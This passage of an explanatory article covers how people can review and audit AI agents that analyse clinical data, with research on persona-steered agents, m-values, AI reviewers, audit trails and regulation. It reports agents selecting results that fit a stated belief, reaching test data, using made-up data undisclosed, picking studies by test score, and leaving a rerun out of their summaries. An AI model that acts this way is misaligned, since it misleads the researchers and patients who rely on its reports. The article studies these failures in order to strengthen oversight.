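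In 41 of 52 checks, participants began by reading the assistant's explanation or code. They often turned to the data only after something looked wrong. This order can mislead reviewers. One participant used the explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then approved the analysis because the result matched. The match wasn't evidence that the analysis was right, because the expectation came from the same faulty procedure. Another participant, checking a list of the top-rated Nivea products, looked at the data and noticed that the assistant had missed everything under the brand name "Nivea Men". Reviewers can avoid some of this problem by writing down their own conclusion before reading the agent's, as the last checkpoint requires.

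A clear explanation can make review worse. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, selected passages, and explanations written by a language model. The explanations let people assess the data quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

Warning reviewers that an AI makes mistakes also has limited value. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals reviewed AI analyses of marketing data. The researchers repeatedly told them that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find some. The participants still frequently missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognise.

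Clinical researchers usually know their data much better than this. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists using an agent, Claude Science, to analyse their own tissue images. All ten assessed the agent's work by inspecting images and drawing on their knowledge of the tissue. Eight had difficulty following what the agent was doing. One received the processed image, saw that the agent was still running, and wanted to stop it "because I don't know what it's doing".

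The agent's static plots often did not let participants check what they needed to. To judge whether software has drawn cell boundaries correctly, a biologist wants to zoom in and switch between markers. Four participants opened the images in napari, a separate viewer, and one of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. A reviewer with less time or patience might have settled for the static plot.

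Reviewers' preferences may be a poor basis for choosing a review tool. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think more deliberately reduced their overreliance on AI, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

### Opposite conclusions that passed review

These reviewers were all looking for mistakes, but a selectively chosen analysis may not contain any. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether reviewers would object to analyses by agents steered only by a stated belief.

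They chose four questions on which researchers disagree:

- Does immigration affect public support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health?
- Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria, Firmicutes and Bacteroidetes, affect body mass index?

The coffee data came from a large American health survey with laboratory measurements, and the gut data came from 5,912 people in a public research cohort. Both are much closer to clinical research than the football and share-trading data in earlier experiments with agents.

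For each question, Miao and colleagues wrote two opposing personas. Each stated a belief in a short paragraph (for example, that immigration is broadly beneficial) and ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Unlike the most aggressive persona used by Bertran and colleagues, none included a request for a particular result. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents per persona on each question, for 160 runs in all. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report.

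The agents' personas changed their answers. Agents with pro-immigration views tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and agents with anti-immigration views tended to report the opposite. The gap between their average estimates was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Agents that favoured coffee reported more positive effects on health than agents that opposed it. In the questions about social media and gut bacteria, agents that believed in an effect reported larger ones than sceptical agents did.

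A real but ambiguous signal cannot fully explain the gap between the two groups. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any true link with welfare attitudes. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, though the gap was smaller. A gap also remained when the researchers fixed the estimand in advance, and when they replaced the Claude agents with Codex.

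The agents differed from each other even more in how certain their results appeared. A *Z-statistic* is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 usually count as significant. The average Z-statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7 on immigration, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

An AI reviewer then checked the 160 analyses for major methodological errors and passed 137. The personas' opposing results come only from those 137, and the pass rates of opposing personas did not differ significantly. Miao and colleagues also gave 40 randomly selected analyses to reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields. Three reviewers judged each analysis without knowing that an agent had written it, and a majority passed 31 of the 40.

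The experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer matched the experts' majority verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses. That is 70 per cent, only slightly more than the roughly 66 per cent expected if two reviewers each passed 78 per cent of analyses at random. The AI reviewer scored 0.52 on AC1, which is better suited to high pass rates.

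These pass rates are weak evidence about coding errors, because both the experts and the AI reviewer saw a structured summary of the outcome, exposure, sample, covariates, model and standard errors. The example summaries that Miao and colleagues published contain neither code nor an estimate, so a reviewer could not have noticed a suspicious result or a coding error such as a strict inequality that dropped 184 eyes. Another agent had also checked each script before the review and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. The experiment therefore shows that opposing analyses can look equally defensible in summary, but not that 78 per cent of agents' analyses are correct.

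### How the belief got into the result

Miao and colleagues logged all 100 models from each run, so they could see when the opposing agents diverged. The agents' average results were nearly identical after the first round. The gap then widened each round because each agent used its earlier results to decide which models to try next, which is bias through *exploration*. At the end, agents tended to report a model that fitted their belief better than the average model from their last round, which is bias through *selection*. Both kinds of bias contributed substantially on all four questions.

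The agents' notes show how reasonable this can look. Two agents fitted a simple regression and found essentially the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between the countries had produced it, and planned to adjust for them. Either response would be defensible in a paper, but it is biased to look harder for a flaw when the result is unwelcome.

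The choice of measure mattered most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used new arrivals favoured positive ones. Agents with pro-immigration views had about twice the odds of using new arrivals. (Their choices did not always help their side. Adjusting for stable differences between countries, as the agent above planned to do, made a positive result less likely across the full set of models.)

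A reviewer cannot tell from one report whether the analysis was selectively chosen. Suppose a report finds that coffee drinkers have lower blood pressure, after sensible adjustments for age, smoking and income. The agent might have planned that analysis in advance and run nothing else, or it might have run 100 analyses and reported the most favourable. The final report, the data and the code for the reported model could be identical in both cases. Ang and colleagues warn that keeping only the final successful run may conceal the alternatives tried. To judge whether the agent selected the result, a reviewer needs either a record of those alternatives or an estimate of what they would have shown.

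### The m-value

To provide that estimate, Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* (multiverse value), which shows how extreme a reported result is among the defensible alternatives. For a reported result *t*:

*m*(*t*) = 2 × min{ Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≤ *t*], Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≥ *t*] }

Here *D* is the fixed dataset, *A* is an analysis path drawn at random from the defensible ones, and *T*(*D*, *A*) is the result of that path. The formula doubles the smaller of two shares, the share of paths with results at or below *t* and the share with results at or above *t*.

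Nobody can list all the defensible analyses of a dataset, so Miao and colleagues use AI agents to sample them, a method they call the *Agentic Bootstrap*. A language model writes two opposing personas and a neutral one. Several agents per persona then analyse the data and log every statistical model they fit, including those they would not report. An AI reviewer removes models with major errors, and the remaining results form the reference distribution. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced over 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed this review, at a total cost of about $100.

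Suppose a team analyses hospital records and reports that a drug reduces readmissions, and agents log 200 acceptable analyses of the same records. Four of them show a reduction at least as large as the reported one. The nearer tail therefore contains 4/200 = 0.02 of the analyses, and the m-value is twice that, or 0.04. The doubling follows the usual convention for two-sided p-values, which also allows for equally unusual results in the opposite direction.

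This estimate is rough because only four analyses fall in the tail. Even if all 200 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.10. The agent builds on its earlier attempts, so analyses from a single run are not independent. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

The p-value accounts for how results vary between samples of patients under a single analysis, whereas the m-value accounts for how they vary between analyses of the same patients. In the readmissions example, if the p-value were 0.001 and the m-value 0.04, chance differences between patients would be an unlikely explanation under the chosen model, but few other defensible models would give such a large effect. If the m-value were 0.60 instead, the result would be both statistically significant and typical of what defensible models give.

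Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses of immigration by 42 human teams. Of these analyses, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected if the teams had drawn them at random from the reference distribution. Among statistically significant analyses, the share below 0.05 was 40 per cent for the human teams and 16.7 per cent for the agents. The middle 95 per cent of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

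Miao and colleagues read the excess of extreme human results as consistent with substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but other explanations are possible. The agents' models had to pass review to enter the reference distribution, while the human analyses were included as reported. A team that ignored the resemblance between people in the same country would get too small a standard error, and therefore too extreme a Z-statistic, even if it reported its results unselectively. About a fifth of the human analyses also used types of model that the agents never produced.

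### What a low or high m-value can hide

The m-value depends on which analyses count as defensible. In the hospital example, suppose a clinician rules out one definition of readmission because it includes planned visits. Half of the 200 analyses used that definition, but none of the four extreme ones did. Excluding that half raises the nearer tail from 4/200 to 4/100 and the m-value from 0.04 to 0.08, although the claim and the patients are the same.

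Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the agent, the personas and the prompts, and want researchers to fix and report all three. When they rebuilt the reference distribution with Codex, 93 per cent of the human analyses stayed on the same side of 0.05. This suggests that the choice between those two agents made little difference on that question. It doesn't rule out gaps common to both, such as a method that human specialists use but language models rarely try.

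A typical analysis can also be wrong. Most of the agent's plans for the Moorfields data led to the same faulty cohort, so that cohort would look normal in a reference distribution built from such runs. Confounding can be worse. If doctors gave the drug mainly to healthier patients and nobody recorded how healthy they were, almost every analysis might show a benefit, with a high m-value and a low p-value, even if the drug did nothing.

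The best analysis can likewise be rare. If 190 of 200 analyses treated a patient's two eyes as independent, the ten that handled them correctly could look like outliers. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask why a team chose its method, and there may be a good answer. In a confirmatory trial, the team has usually fixed the method before seeing the outcomes. A low m-value would then still show that the result depends on the method, but it would not suggest that anyone chose the method to get that result.

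### More analyses than anyone can read

In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each agent run took about 15 minutes, cost $1.68 and produced 100 models. A statistician who spent ten minutes on each model would need almost 17 hours to review one run. The Duke Clinical Research Institute has concluded that people cannot review every AI output at scale, so teams have to decide what to check.

Reviewers can start with the items most likely to be wrong, an approach called risk-based sampling. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested this on artificial datasets that imitate values collected from scientific papers, with errors in 15 per cent of the records. Automatic checks ranked the records by how suspicious they looked. Reviewing the top 10 per cent found 64 per cent of all errors, while a random 10 per cent would have found only 10 per cent. For 1,000 records with 150 errors,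 that means finding 96 errors in 100 checks instead of 15.

These were mostly errors in individual values, such as wrong units or swapped labels. The errors that the automatic checks missed tended to produce plausible values, as silent errors in an analysis do. A team that uses such a ranking should therefore also check a small random sample, because the ranking does not identify the errors it misses.

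AI reviewers can read everything, and some of them find many errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they all caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems caught 57 to 73 per cent of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5 per cent of even the blatant ones.

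In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which he created by deleting information from a paper. Selective reporting is also an omission, since the report leaves out the other 99 models. AI reviewers may therefore be weakest at detecting selective reporting.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would greatly affect the workload of human reviewers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 analyses are flawed, and an AI reviewer catches 40 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the 950 sound ones. People then have to examine 135 analyses, 95 of which are sound. After a few weeks, they may start to dismiss the flags.

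People can also use an AI reviewer as an assistant. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built "audit agents" that answer a scientist's questions about how another agent did its research. In their test, scientists with an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. However, the developers were testing their own system, and the manual reviewers had only the paper and code, while the audit agents could also search the full record of the work. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from access to the record. In real use, the audit agents found one serious problem: the research agent had gained access to the test data while developing a model. The team went back to an earlier version, blocked that access and repeated the affected work.

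### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors independently, both will miss only 9 per cent. If they miss the same errors, 30 per cent still get through. Models trained on similar text are likely to fall somewhere between the two. Litvak's pooled result suggests that different systems find partly different errors, so a team that wants several AI reviewers should choose models from different developers.

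Miao and colleagues used a different company's model to review their agents' work for this reason, while the auditor in the study by Bertran and colleagues was one of the models that had done the analyses. Even models from different companies may have learned the same bad practice from published research, such as adjusting for a variable that depends on the outcome. The traffic lights that helped the physicians have this weakness too. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light turns green on wrong advice, which may make the physician trust it more. Ang and colleagues also point out that agreement among several agents does not replace independent biological validation.

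Independent reanalysis avoids some of these problems. It resembles the double programming used in trials, except that the second analyst receives only the question, the definitions and the raw data, and chooses the method. An analyst who started from a processed table could inherit its faults, as happened with the cancer microbiome data. Reanalysis takes far more work than reading a report, so most teams could do it only for their main results. The Agentic Bootstrap is a less laborious version for judging whether an analysis was selectively chosen, because one reference distribution can serve every claim about the same question and data. However, it relies on language models for both the analyses and the review.

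A research group can measure how well its reviewers perform by planting errors, as Litvak did. It could take old analyses it knows are sound, insert a strict inequality in one and a forbidden covariate in another, and mix them with the normal work. Reviewers should know that this happens, but not which analyses contain the errors. If they catch six out of ten, their true detection rate could be from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the group would need many months of results. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones, and Litvak warns that nobody knows how his compare with the errors in actual papers.

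## What must the audit trail record?

An *audit trail* is a time-stamped record of what people and software did to the data and who approved it. A good one lets an outsider recompute the result and see who approved each important choice and which analyses the agent tried and dropped. Drug regulators have long required audit trails for trial data, but their rules barely cover dropped analyses.

### Rules that already apply to trial data

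In the United States, the main rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11). Its central section, *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* (eCFR), requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that "independently record" when operators create, modify or delete a record. If a nurse corrects an HbA1c of 78 to 7.8, the correction must not obscure the 78. The organisation must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. It also needs checks that stop unauthorised people from altering records, and written policies that hold people responsible for what they sign electronically.

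The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) is the European edition of the international standard for running trials. Its main part, which has applied since July 2025, covers the analysis in more detail. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) should be able to trace every transformation of the data. It should define in advance who belongs in each analysis and document why it excluded anyone. After unblinding, it should depart from the planned analysis only in exceptional circumstances, and the trial report should disclose any departure. Each output should carry a date and time and be traceable to the program that produced it.

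The guideline also expects trial systems to log workflow actions and changes to users' permissions, as well as edits to the data. Under the guideline, nobody should switch the audit trail off, and people should be able to interpret it. Corrections should name "the person or computerised system" that made them, so the guideline already allows for changes by software.

### Where the rules fall short for agents

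Part 11 covers the actions of "operators". If an agent works overnight under a statistician's login, the trail may attribute all its actions to her, so nobody can later tell her exclusions from the agent's. Giving the agent its own account is a fairly easy fix.

The gap around abandoned analyses is more serious. The European Medicines Agency expects sponsors to keep the programming records for the outputs they use to report trial results. If an agent fits 100 models and reports one, that wording does not clearly cover the other 99. This matters less in a trial with a detailed analysis plan, because the sponsor has to document departures from it, but exploratory work often has no such plan.

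Much exploratory work also falls outside the guideline, which applies to drug trials whose results a sponsor intends to submit to regulators. Its principles may extend to other drug trials, but a university group that analyses hospital records or tumour samples for a journal article may have no comparable duty.

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) describes a related gap at the hospitals and clinics that host trials. An AI tool that draws up screening lists or flags safety signals can influence a trial without appearing in the protocol as something under study. The hospital or clinic then has to work out which documents an inspector would need to reconstruct a decision that the tool influenced. Wójcik and colleagues propose a framework for this, which they call preliminary and unvalidated.

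### What an agent's trail adds

An agent that chooses methods needs a fuller record than a conventional statistical program does.

| Item | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Every prompt and guidance file, including later rewrites | A request to favour one hypothesis, or a new prompt after a disappointing answer |
| Versions | The exact model and its settings, software packages, reference databases | A model update between two runs |
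| Data fingerprints | A hash and a row count for each file, before and after every step | 83,088 rows where the plan implies 35,949 |
| Choices | The option taken, the alternatives, the reason, and whether outcomes were visible | A definition that changed after the results came in |
| Runs | Every model fitted, with its estimate, including failed and discarded ones | How many analyses lie behind the published one |
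| Repairs | The error, the code before and after, and any change in patients, thresholds or formula | A loosened threshold, or a rerun that the agent's summary left out |
| Human decisions | Who approved, rejected or overrode what, and on what evidence | A consequential step that nobody reviewed |

A complete list of runs also supplies results from which a team can estimate an m-value.

A data fingerprint, or hash, shows that a file has changed but not how. Sorting a table by age changes its hash even though the patients are the same, so the trail also needs row counts and patient lists. Hashes can also protect the trail itself. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, deleting or editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. This only works if a copy of the latest hash is stored where people who can edit the trail cannot reach it, since otherwise they could recalculate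 the whole chain.

For the same reason, the agent should not keep its own log. Software outside the agent's control would have recorded the rerun that the Moorfields agent failed to mention. The log can still include the agent's reasons, as long as it labels them as the agent's account.

### A sample entry for a changed cohort rule

Suppose that a study of diabetes in three hospitals includes patients with an HbA1c of at least 6.5 per cent. Hospital C reports HbA1c in millimoles per mole (mmol/mol), a unit in which the same threshold is 48 and most healthy people score in the thirties. The code ignores units, so "at least 6.5" lets in everyone at hospital C. The agent notices and proposes a new rule. The entry might look like this, with all details invented:

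| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 0147, 14 September 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Proposed by | Analysis agent, under its own account (model version and prompt file attached) |
| Trigger | All 1,130 patients at hospital C pass the rule, compared with 41 per cent at A and B |
| Old rule | HbA1c at least 6.5, units ignored: 4,210 patients |
| New rule | At least 6.5 per cent at A and B, at least 48 mmol/mol at C: 3,492 patients |
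| Alternatives | Drop hospital C: 3,080 patients. Convert C's values to per cent and round to one decimal place: 3,515 patients |
| Evidence | Hospital C's data dictionary gives the unit as mmol/mol |
| Uncertainty | Nine values at C lie between 6.5 and 15 and may already be in per cent |
| Outcome data | Locked, no access by the agent |
| Files | Hashes of the old table, the new table and the code |
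| Later steps affected | Baseline table and all models |
| Decision | Approved by the study statistician, by name, at 11:20 UTC, on condition that the laboratory checks the nine values |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 0146 |

Recording the alternatives is useful here because one of them could admit 23 patients who are below the threshold. A value of 47 mmol/mol converts to 6.45 per cent, which would meet the threshold if rounded up to 6.5.

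If the laboratory confirms that the nine odd values are in per cent, the correction goes into a new entry, and entry 0147 stays unchanged. The new entry restores those patients and brings the cohort to 3,501. Anyone with access to the original table can apply both rules and check the counts without relying on the agent's explanation.

Several of these fields come from Ang and colleagues, who propose that a decision record should include the decision, the alternatives, the evidence or rule applied, the uncertainty, the action chosen, the approver and the files affected. They also propose that records of human involvement should distinguish between an instruction, optional feedback, an expert's assessment, a mandatory approval, a rejection and an override. Otherwise, a clinician's passing comment could later look like formal approval.

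### Tracing a claim back to its data

An audit trail also needs links between its entries, because separate entries are hard to follow across a long analysis. PROV, a general model from the web standards body W3C, describes three kinds of thing: *entities*, such as datasets, programs and results; *activities*, such as filtering a table; and *agents*, which bear responsibility and include people, institutions and software.

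In the diabetes example, the new cohort table is an entity. A filtering activity generated it from the old table and the new rule. The analysis agent carried out that activity on behalf of the statistician. If every step has such links, a reader can trace a published number back to the original records. The team can also follow the links forwards: if hospital C later finds that its laboratory mislabelled a month of samples, they can list every result that depends on those samples.

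Existing tools record much of this. Ang and colleagues mention CWLProv, which stores the provenance of computational workflows in a structured form, and BioCompute Objects, which are standardised descriptions of an analysis. But a record of how researchers produced a result does not show that the result supports their claim. For example, genetic data from bacteria can yield a reproducible family tree that doesn't prove that an infection spread from one hospital ward to another. A reader would also need to know the sampling dates and the threshold for calling two samples related, among other things, to judge whether it did.

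To cover this, Ang and colleagues propose a *claim-to-evidence graph*, which links each claim to the interpretation, statistical result, analytical choices, software runs and samples behind it. Each link in the chain has a version, a time and a responsible person or system. The graph also marks how strong the support is, for instance whether a finding is only statistically supported or has also held up in other patients. (ProCARE's evidence certificates put part of this idea into practice.)

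### THREAD-Bio

Ang and colleagues combine these ideas in THREAD-Bio, short for Traceable History of Research Evidence, Agent Actions, and Decisions in Bioinformatics. It has ten domains:

| Domain | Minimum information to report |
|---|---|
| A. Question and design | Research question, population, comparison, experimental units, biological constraints |
| B. Data and references | Samples, metadata, reference resources and their versions, changes made by the agent |
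| C. Agent | Model or system, version, roles, use of memory, coordination between agents |
| D. Instructions and decision rights | What the agent may do alone, may do with approval, or may not do |
| E. Tool execution | Commands, environments, retries, failures, substitutions, outputs |
| F. Analytical validation | Checks of execution, design and inference, including failures and decisions to abstain |
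| G. Biological validation | Controls, contradictory evidence, external support, limits of interpretation |
| H. Human oversight | Reviewers, approvals, rejections, overrides |
| I. Reproducibility package | Data, code, parameters, environments, records of the agent's actions |
| J. Ethics and governance | Privacy, security, access permissions, disclosure of the agent's contribution |

Domains D and H are among the most specific to agents, and Ang and colleagues found that published papers covered them inconsistently. Some systems already keep part of the record. For example, BRAD, which searches for biomarkers, keeps detailed logs of its decisions and links its answers to the literature.

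Filling in ten domains for every command would be too much work, so THREAD-Bio uses *event-based reporting*. Software summarises routine operations, and the team keeps an explicit record only when the agent does something consequential, such as excluding a sample or changing the main comparison. This makes the trail readable, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as consequential, and they might not have included the threshold in a strict inequality. Logging model fits takes little effort, so it seems safer to keep all of them, with their estimates, and write explanations only for important decisions.

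THREAD-Bio is a proposal and not yet a standard. Its designers want independent researchers to apply it to the same systems and measure how long it takes, how often they agree, and whether its records expose errors that ordinary logs miss. The designers say the framework should change or shrink if reviewers cannot tell the domains apart or if the work outweighs the benefit.

### Do logs help reviewers find errors?

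The best direct evidence comes from machine learning, not medicine. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which design experiments, run them and write papers. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task the researchers invented so that it could not have appeared in the training data.

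In one experiment, researchers secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random, so even a perfect model would match only about 80 or 70 per cent of them. Yet three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported an accuracy of 100 per cent. Neither of the two systems tested had used the test labels to improve its score, but in seven of their 40 runs they had used only part of the supplied data or made up their own. The finished papers did not always disclose this. When they didn't, someone who read only the paper would have seen an excellent score on what looked like the assigned dataset.

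In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which study to report. They gave each system five candidate studies, then swapped the test scores so that the weakest candidate in training and validation had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 49 per cent of the time, up from zero, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent. If a paper presents only the selected study, readers cannot see that it may have been chosen for its test score, which would be a reason to doubt the reported accuracy.

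Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of flaw, using 200 research projects for each kind, half of them flawed. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Paper alone: flaws caught / false alarms | With logs and code: flaws caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of test datasets | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
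| Data leakage | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misuse of performance measures | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| Overall | 47% / 44% | 78% / 30% |

The auditor did little better than chance when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped it detect every type of flaw, most of all data leakage. But the auditor still missed a third of selective reporting cases, the flaw for which a complete trail should help most. It also raised so many false alarms that, if only one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

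The experiment cannot separate the benefit of the logs from that of the code, because the auditor received both together. The auditor also had specific instructions for each flaw, which a reviewer of a real analysis would rarely have. For some flaws, including data leakage, the researchers created examples by editing the code and adjusting the logs to match, and a deliberate edit may be easier to spot than a natural mistake. I take the direction of the effect seriously, but I don't expect the same percentages from statisticians reading the logs of a clinical study.

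### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A language model writes the text in a log's "reason" field, and that text may not describe what drove the choice. For example, one agent tested by Gunsilius and colleagues tried to restrain its search but still favoured significant results, so a log of its stated intentions would have given reviewers false reassurance.

A longer explanation would not solve this. Ang and colleagues require only a short summary that people can inspect, not the model's private reasoning. A reviewer can check whether the data dictionary gives hospital C's unit as mmol/mol, which matters more than whether the agent was "thinking" about it. When a choice can't be checked this way, the team can replay the agent, as Gunsilius and colleagues did.

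### Rerunning the code and rerunning the agent

Recomputing a published number requires the data, the final code and the same software environment, but not the language model that wrote the code. If the audit trail preserves all three, reviewers can still recompute the number after the model is no longer available.

Repeating the agent's choices is harder because companies retire the models they host. The AI Scientist v2 originally used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code, but that model was deprecated in August 2025, so Luo and colleagues replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini for their study. The system they tested was therefore not quite the one its developers had released. Part 11 requires the audit trail to be kept as long as the trial records, which can easily be longer than a hosted model stays available.

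A team that expects to need replays should run them before publication, while the model still exists. It can also use a model whose files it can store and fingerprint. Even then, runs may differ, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The exact model version and prompt would therefore not be enough to recreate what the agent produced, so the log has to preserve it.

### Patient data in the log

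An agent that prints table rows to inspect them can put patients' details into the log. Error messages can do the same, for instance by quoting a date of birth that the code couldn't read. People then give the log to auditors or attach it to a paper, although they would never share the table itself.

Removing personal information from an audit trail conflicts with the idea of a record that nobody can alter. The European Medicines Agency allows changes in rare circumstances, such as when personal information was included by mistake, provided that someone logs the change and the reason for it. A practical design keeps patient-level text in a separate, restricted store and puts only its hash in the main log, so the team can delete the text without breaking the hash chain.

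Hashing a patient's identification number doesn't make it anonymous. If there are a billion possible numbers, a computer can hash them all within minutes and look for a match. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

### Who reads the trail?

An audit trail can prevent harm only if someone reviews it in time, though a later review may help explain what went wrong. The European Medicines Agency wants audit trail reviews to be planned, with more attention to higher-risk data and processes.

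If the system is an agent, a program could summarize its audit trail on one page before each checkpoint. The summary might list the number of models fitted, every change to the cohort or formula, all overrides, and any period when the agent could see the outcomes. The reviewer would then read the entries behind anything unexpected, plus a few chosen at random. If the summary lists 62 models and the draft paper mentions one, the reviewer can ask why the other 61 were left out.

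### What papers disclose now

Published statements about AI use are usually much shorter than an audit trail. Rasool, Ghazi and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Timing, Fracture Complexity and Healthcare-System Factors*, studied 89 patients who had surgery for a broken wrist at a Manchester hospital. They state in their methods section that they used ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol to help check statistical calculations, organise and interpret output, and review how clearly they had reported the statistics. It also helped with the English and formatting. They remained responsible for selecting and verifying the analyses, and reviewed the AI's suggestions.

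This statement is fairly good for its kind because it names the model and separates statistical help from language editing. The statement in Wójcik and colleagues' methods section mentions "generative AI tools" for editing, organisation and formatting, but does not name a tool or version.

A statement like that of Rasool and colleagues may be enough when an assistant checks work that people have designed, but readers would need more detail if an agent had chosen the methods. Only 13 patients in their study had complications, so they added a second type of regression that works better with small numbers. If an agent had proposed such an addition in another study, readers would want to know whether it did so before or after seeing the main result, and whether it had also tried other models.

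Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code for research that AI systems carry out autonomously. When a study uses patient data, authors could submit the log without patient-level details and summarise it in the paper. In the invented diabetes study, the summary might read, "An analysis agent proposed 14 changes to the plan, and the study statistician approved 11, all before we unlocked the outcomes. The agent fitted 62 models, which we list with their estimates in the supplement."

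## What do regulators require, and who is responsible?

Neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) seems to have written rules specifically for agents that choose their own analysis methods. Both apply their general expectations about AI and trial statistics, which hold the company behind a drug responsible for the analysis, whatever software produced it. These expectations cover evidence that companies submit to regulators, so they mostly don't apply to university studies published only in journals. Researchers on those studies answer instead to an ethics committee, the owners of the data and the journal.

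### The FDA draft

The main American document is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information or data to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI used in drug discovery, as well as AI used only to save work, such as by drafting a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It therefore clearly covers an agent that fits a trial's main model, but not one that only corrects spelling in the trial report.

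FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, described the guidance as a draft in mid-2026, and there was no sign of a final version by late November. Even a final version would not be binding, because companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. The draft draws on experience with more than 500 submissions from 2016 to 2023, nearly all of which must predate analysis agents.

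It is hard to predict when more guidance will come. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency's drug centre had a document on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations on its list of planned guidance, but the centre doesn't have to follow that list. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner who championed AI and the chief AI officer have left, though the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority.

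Since 16 November 2026, the FDA has written "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order. The new term is therefore useful when searching for newer documents. FDA (2026) explains that older guidance stands as written and that the change gives companies no new duties.

### How the FDA rates risk

The FDA wants the amount of checking to depend on *model risk*, which combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the AI's output counts compared with the other evidence on the same question. *Decision consequence* is how much harm a wrong answer to that question could do.

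FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which need 24 hours of monitoring in hospital. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is also high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so the AI's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

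The sample lowers the risk because it is a separate measurement. A colleague who looked at the AI's verdict and agreed with it would lower the risk much less. Similarly, a statistician who reads an agent's reasons and approves them adds less independent evidence than one who analyses the data in another way.

### An agent that fills in missing results

Suppose the diabetes trial used as an example earlier has missing data. Among patients with a reading at 24 weeks, HbA1c has fallen by 1.0 percentage point on the drug and 0.6 points on placebo. However, a fifth of the drug group and a tenth of the placebo group have no reading, and an agent chooses how to fill the gaps. Here are three of its options, with invented figures:

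- If the missing patients did as well as the others in their own group, the drug's effect is 0.40 points.
- If the missing patients in both groups did only as well as placebo patients, the effect is 0.32 points.
- If the missing patients in both groups didn't improve at all, the effect is 0.26 points.

The first assumption is reasonable if people left because they moved house, and the second if they stopped taking the drug and lost its benefit. The trial data can't show which is right, because the readings needed to tell are missing. If doctors consider an effect below 0.3 points too small to matter, the agent's choice of assumption decides whether the drug looks worthwhile.

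The draft's seven steps might apply to this agent as follows.

| Step | What the company does | In this trial |
|---|---|---|
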